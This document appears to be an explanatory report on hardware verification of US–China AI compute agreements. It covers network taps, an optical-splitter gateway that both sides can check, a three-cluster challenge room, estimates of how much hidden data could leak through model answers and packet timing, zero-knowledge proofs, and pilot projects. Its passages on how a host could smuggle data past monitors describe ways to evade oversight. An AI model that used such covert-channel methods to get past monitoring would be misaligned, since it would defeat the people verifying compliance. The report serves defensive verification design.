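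The IAEA made good use of overlapping seals and cameras when Iran moved its centrifuge workshop in 2022. Inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj before taking down the cameras. When the machines reached Natanz that April, inspectors installed cameras before removing the seals, according to the IAEA (2022). Iran could not have run the machines unobserved at any point in either handover without breaking a seal. A tap repair can follow the same order if the parties unplug the server and seal its network port before removing the tap.

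Overlapping monitors protect against accidents much better than against a host that wants the monitoring to end. In June 2022 Iran had all the equipment that went beyond its safeguards agreement removed at once. About 40 other cameras stayed because that agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Basing monitors on different legal commitments, as well as different technology, therefore helps, although even that didn't preserve access after the 2025 attacks.

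The parties can also agree in advance on the consequences of a gap in monitoring. Iran held that its September 2021 concessions were not "legal obligations", which left the IAEA arguing about what it was entitled to service. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation and also treat it as a sign of a more serious one. To assess a gap, the parties could use Scher and Thiergart's test of whether enough unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

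Suppose the agreement allows the host 30,000 unmonitored chip-hours a year, three times what accidental failures should use. At the speed in the table, that is about 10^23 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Every hour without a working tap counts against the allowance, whatever the cause, so nobody has to prove that the host broke a tap on purpose. Once the allowance runs out, any server with a broken tap has to stay off. Delays caused by the inspectors need a separate rule, or the verifier could use up the host's allowance by sending them late. For example, the host might fit a sealed spare itself on camera and let the inspectors check it when they arrive.

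A deadline still doesn't guarantee that the host will grant access. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, and it pointed this out to Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026). More than a year later, its inspectors were still waiting for access. If a host refuses all access, the other party's only unilateral remedy may be to stop observing the limits itself.

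## Designs that need no processor trusted by both sides

Joint reviews, teardowns and two-signature updates are all meant to make one device acceptable to two rivals. In the system overview of June 2026, Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to processors that rival states can both trust. Instead, each side would bring a processor it trusts, and simple optical parts would let each side check what the other's processor sends.

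Like Ilhan and colleagues, Cankaya doubts that anyone can show that a complex chip is free of Trojans. Cankaya says arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A tap is hard to make that simple because the part that turns light into bits needs a sophisticated signal processor. Securing such a part well enough for even one country's agencies takes years, but Cankaya wants monitors that the parties can deploy within weeks or months.

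In the alternative design, the host recomputes every hash that leaves the hashing device. The verifier can trust a device it built at home, and it need not tell the host anything about the chip. If every bit that comes out is the one the host expected, the host has little reason to care what the chip contains.

### Optical splitters

An optical splitter divides the light in one fiber between two. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibers so that some of the light crosses over. This kind of splitter has no chip, program or power supply. One branch goes to the intended recipient and the other to the party that wants a copy. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops that party from sending anything back into the line.

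Both sides still have to inspect these parts, since a fake splitter could contain electronics. Cankaya thinks this is manageable because inspectors need only confirm that a part contains no logic, and they can examine a fused splitter under a microscope. If inspectors must break a part to be sure, the parties can fit a spare and take the original to a laboratory. They could choose the parts at random, as with taps, but each one would be far easier to understand than a chip.

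A splitter also dims the signal, because each branch gets only part of the light. In the April 2026 note on network taps, Cankaya says it is unresolved whether the fastest links inside a data center have enough light to spare. The loss matters less on links to the outside world, where a device can receive the traffic and send it out again at full strength.

### The gateway, step by step

Cankaya and colleagues use these parts in a design for a secure gateway. In the running example, each of the 1,000 servers has its own tap, but the gateway sits on the links between the data center and the outside world, so all traffic entering or leaving the building must pass through it. A large site would probably divide the work among many gateways.

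Traffic on these links usually arrives encrypted. The gateway sits just inside the point where the host decrypts this traffic, so it handles readable data. If the host also encrypts traffic within the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the host stores the keys.

When an AI model in the data center answers a user, the answer leaves in packets, each with a header that holds addresses and other delivery information. Some header fields, such as the number that identifies a connection, can take almost any value, and a dishonest host could use that freedom to send hidden messages. Setting these values by a fixed rule would remove the freedom, but outsiders could then predict them and hijack connections. The values therefore have to be random, and neither side may choose them alone.

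The two sides generate the random values jointly, using the same commit-and-reveal method they could use to pick taps for teardown. Their devices do this in bulk beforehand, and the gateway uses the values strictly in order, so traffic doesn't have to wait.

A component called an active warden then cleans the headers by overwriting the free fields with the joint random numbers and setting any padding to zero. It keeps a table of about 200 bytes per connection to send replies to the right place. Both sides watch its output through splitters and can check that it used the right numbers.

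The gateway then holds the packets for roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message. A model typically takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token, so most users would hardly notice the delay.

The gateway also hashes the contents of the packets, without the headers. Each hash covers an agreed number of packets. If that number is 150, and the model sends one answer of 120 packets followed by one of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second. The host has to record which answers each hash covers, because it will need both answers if the verifier challenges that first hash. Smaller groups produce more hashes to store, but if a single hash covered a whole month, the parties would have to recompute a month's work to check it.

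The hashes travel to the verifier on their own fiber, and a splitter gives the host a copy of each one. They first pass through a device that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light's color or exact timing. Because the host controls this device, it could hold each batch until the host has checked it.

| Component | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
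|---|---|---|
| Splitters and isolators | Both sides | Both inspect them |
| Two random number devices | Each side relies on its own | Each side commits before it sees the other's numbers |
| Header cleaner | Neither side has to trust it | Both compare its output with the joint random numbers |
| Hash processor | The verifier | The host recomputes every hash |
| Device that re-times the hashes | The host | The verifier compares what went in with what came out |

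Some of these checks detect cheating without blocking it, because a splitter only shows what has already passed. Cankaya accepts this limit on the assumption that each party wants to keep its cheating secret. Such a party won't cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. This reassures the verifier more than the host, because the host can't take back a leaked secret.

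### Answering challenges without a shared computer

When the verifier challenges a hash, somebody has to check the stored data behind it. The running example assumed a computer that both sides accept, which brings back the problem of joint trust. In Cankaya's overview, three small clusters inside the host's building replace this computer, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

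Splitters feed the same challenge and the same stored data to all three clusters. Each cluster hashes the data, re-runs the declared work and screens it for violations. The results leave the room only if they match, and then only in a short, fixed form, such as the list of hashes that passed. A disagreement starts an investigation.

Re-running AI work takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to verify fully. Each party therefore runs the check through a small device that it trusts. The device sends the inputs to an ordinary AI chip without the result that the host declared, then compares the chip's result with the declared one. A compromised chip can't copy a result it hasn't received, so it has to do the computation to produce a match.

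This room poses a greater risk to the host than the gateway does, because the verifier's cluster handles the host's models and its users' data in readable form. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. But the clusters may fit in three racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data center.

### Which measures remain

The host no longer has to understand the verifier's chip, so it can skip most of the joint design review and the search for Trojans. Each side can use its own supply chain. Cankaya and colleagues suggest building the devices from FPGAs, commercial chips whose circuits the buyer sets after manufacture. Because the design doesn't exist yet when the chip is made, an attacker in the factory can't easily plant a Trojan in it.

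Updates should also be simpler. The verifier could fix a flaw in its hashing device without the host's signature, and without revealing the flaw, because the host checks only whether the hashes are right. This would avoid much of the deadlock that can occur when both sides have to sign. The verifier would still have to bring the corrected device into the building, and the two sides would still have to agree on any change to what the device hashes.

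The host's copy of the hashes protects only the host. The host could still swap the device for a look-alike, so the verifier still needs chain of custody, inspections and a way to recognize its own device. Cankaya doesn't expect seals to be enough and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will monitor the equipment continuously.

Installation matters more than before, because one undeclared cable around the gateway could defeat it completely. Cankaya and colleagues assume that data can leave the building only through the gateway, which also requires controlling radio signals and signals sent over power lines. Possible defenses include power-line filters, jamming and sensors that sound an alarm. But the overview does not cover how to set up the system securely, and Cankaya lists secure installation of the taps and their power supply among the open questions.

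Maintenance becomes more urgent because all outside traffic depends on the gateway. In an example from Cankaya's April note, a group of 256 AI chips earns $100,000 a day answering users. At that rate, the host in the running example, which has 8,000 chips, would lose about $3 million in a day without outside traffic, so it would want spare gateways and fast repairs.

The method also doesn't work for every monitor. Two good power meters on the same cable will give slightly different readings, so the host can't recompute a reading the way it recomputes a hash. Power meters and cameras would still need reviewed designs or strict limits on what they send.

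Finally, the parties cannot tell from a mismatch who caused it. A wrong hash could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree beforehand on how an investigation would proceed, but does not specify the procedure.

### What a perfect gateway would miss

A host that secretly trained a model in its own data center would have to hide the results in traffic that passes every check. If it sent the model out openly, the gateway would hash the file and a challenge might expose it. If it used the model to answer users, re-running the requests with the declared model would give different answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much the host could hide in this traffic if the gateway worked perfectly.

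Most of the capacity for hidden information would be in the AI model's answers. Chips round off numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits. Re-running the same work may give a slightly different answer, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest host can use this tolerance to hide information in the answers. In published tests on a Qwen model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, replay checks left less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical capacity. A token from that vocabulary can carry at most about 17 bits, so at most roughly 0.1 bits per token remained.

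If 200,000 AI chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. At the same rate per token, the 8,000 chips in the running example would need about 58 days to send the full model, or about two weeks to send the compressed 250 GB version. These are worst cases, in which every chip is busy answering users and the host controls all the answers.

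Apparent failures could carry much less data. In one of Meta's training runs, an AI chip failed about once per 50,000 hours of operation. At that rate, 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. Even if the host faked them all and hid 13 bits in each, it would leak only about 1 kilobit a day, and leaking a 1 TB model would take around 20 million years.

The main remedy is to make the answers exactly reproducible, so that the verifier no longer has to tolerate any difference. The host would log its software versions, its random seeds and how it grouped users' requests, and the verifier would replay the work under the same conditions. Cankaya and colleagues note that many systems already give identical results when those conditions are fixed. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which in 2026 published fully deterministic software for a large production model and reported little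 loss of speed. Alternatively, the gateway could add a little noise to the model's calculations before the model picks each token, which would obscure the digits that vary.

They propose screening the records for suspicious failure rates and, if necessary, having the gateway add false failures that outsiders can't tell from real ones. Fixing the number and order of packets on each connection would remove most of the information that remains in the timing.

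These estimates are still uncertain. Cankaya's April note put the hidden capacity of well-controlled outside links at about 100 bits a second, 400,000 times less than the later figure for answers alone. Cankaya says this estimate needs testing against real traffic, and calls the hidden capacity the most important unknown in deciding whether taps on the outside links are enough.

Even a very slow leak can be useful if the secret result is short. A forbidden experiment might show only whether a new training method works, which takes only one bit to send. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other checks on how the chips spend their time, such as taps inside the data center. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because users' questions can contain almost anything.

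### The case for looking closer to the chips

A gateway monitors what leaves the building, so it can detect secret work only through its results. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers or individual AI chips, which could record the work itself. The guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG proposal would share a secure enclosure with the AI chip, where it could monitor the computation directly.

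The extra visibility could matter a great deal. Cankaya's April note says that Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single group, and that an entire frontier training run could take place in one group without its traffic crossing a tap on the links between groups. Similarly, all 8,000 chips in the running example could work together behind a gateway without their traffic passing through it.

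But devices near the chips are harder for the two sides to check. A guarantee processor that makes decisions about a computation does something much more complicated than hashing. The host would have to trust it not to shut down the chips, and the verifier would have to trust it not to miss anything. The host also can't check a tap's hashes against a complete copy of the traffic between chips, because there is too much traffic to store.

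Cost also favors starting at the outside links. Cankaya calculates in an April note that taps there would need about $885,000 in materials for a data center with 200,000 AI chips, even if traffic were 100 times larger than expected. That is about 0.01 percent of the note's $9.3 billion figure for a comparable site. Taps on the optical links between chips would cost about $19 million to $140 million, or 0.2 to 1.5 percent of that figure.

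The two approaches are compatible. Cankaya and colleagues say that jointly trusted parts would add another layer of defense, though their design doesn't need them. The disagreement is mainly about which to build first. If an agreement came soon, the gateway would have a clear advantage because the parties could build it from parts already on sale. But it would not be enough for an agreement that required detecting small secret experiments.

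### The July 2026 exchange over Plan A

This question came up in a debate about the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. It came out in July 2026 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026).

The plan combines several methods to make sure that monitored chips only answer users and don't train new models. The parties would remove the fast network between racks, limit the remaining links and regularly wipe the chips' memory. Taps would record the traffic, and a separate computer would re-run samples of it. A reader published a critique of these methods in July, and a contributor to the plan replied.

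The reader asked why a rack's memory matters if the verifier checks every bit that leaves. The contributor answered that wiping is a second line of defense in case some information gets past the checks, which seems a good reason given the estimate of 40 megabits a second. But the reader pointed to a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, in which wiping a rack took about 24 hours and, as the reader understood the results, left more than 100 TB untouched. The contributor suggested keeping the drives outside the racks, which might cut the time to 43 minutes.

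They also discussed the computer that re-runs the work, which may leak the host's secrets if it is one the verifier trusts. The reader calculated that leaking a trillion-parameter model at 1 kilobit a second would take about 250 years, but worried about research ideas and users' data, which are much smaller. The contributor agreed that this could be a problem and that how far such leaks can be limited should be treated as an open question. Cankaya's three-cluster design has the same problem because one of the clusters belongs to the verifier.

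Zero-knowledge proofs might make that computer unnecessary. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. In small experiments, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the computation itself. Even at that rate, proving one randomly chosen token in a billion would use about 0.1 percent of a data center's computing power.

The contributor replied that, according to experts, each proof might have to cover all the preceding text, which could multiply the computation needed by 10,000. The proofs would then need ten times the data center's entire capacity. The reader thought that hashing the model's intermediate results would avoid this, but conceded that a host could then expect to hide tens of terabytes before getting caught, instead of a few gigabytes.

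Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback until they improve. The overview cites a test in which one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a hundred chips could produce almost 10,800 proofs a day. If none failed, the challenge formula would give 95 percent confidence that at most 0.028 percent of that day's work was false. But the largest models are far bigger, and reproducing an AI chip's exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem.

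### Prototypes and test sites

Cankaya and colleagues had not built their gateway when they published the design. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, and a typical outside link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other researchers had already used a reprogrammed network switch to build a header cleaner that handled 100 gigabits a second, but one party had to trust it. Stock exchanges also use FPGA-based taps to record trading. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

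Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the project. It came after leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

Amodo has also graded the 17 areas of engineering work that Plan A's approach needs. *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates such monitoring in software, summarizes the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, not 17, so at least one count must be wrong. According to *Fides*, six of the 17 areas are entirely physical, including installing the taps and shielding the building, so software projects can't advance them.

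The mathematics seems to be further along than the building work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports significant progress on methods for checking re-run AI work. But Amodo rated three areas as not on track: the security of the computers that would run these methods, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits. Hostile testing of the re-run method had not started.

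Lucid, a startup, wants to close part of this gap in 18 months. It is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute whose clusters run real work. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, what they are used for and which model is loaded on them. The institute controls the hostile testing and sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid first. Lucid and the institute agreed beforehand to publish the results, including failures.

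This is a sensible division of labor, because a company that tests its own product has a reason to be lenient. But the first setup relies partly on attestations from commercial chips, which Cankaya's design avoids. A good result would therefore provide little evidence on whether rivals can do without a processor they both trust.

Lucid's post sets out plans and targets, such as estimating computation from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. The company says the system is not good enough for a treaty. Nobody has yet worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 AI chips, and Lucid expects the hardest parts to be handling so many devices and proving that each one is correctly installed.
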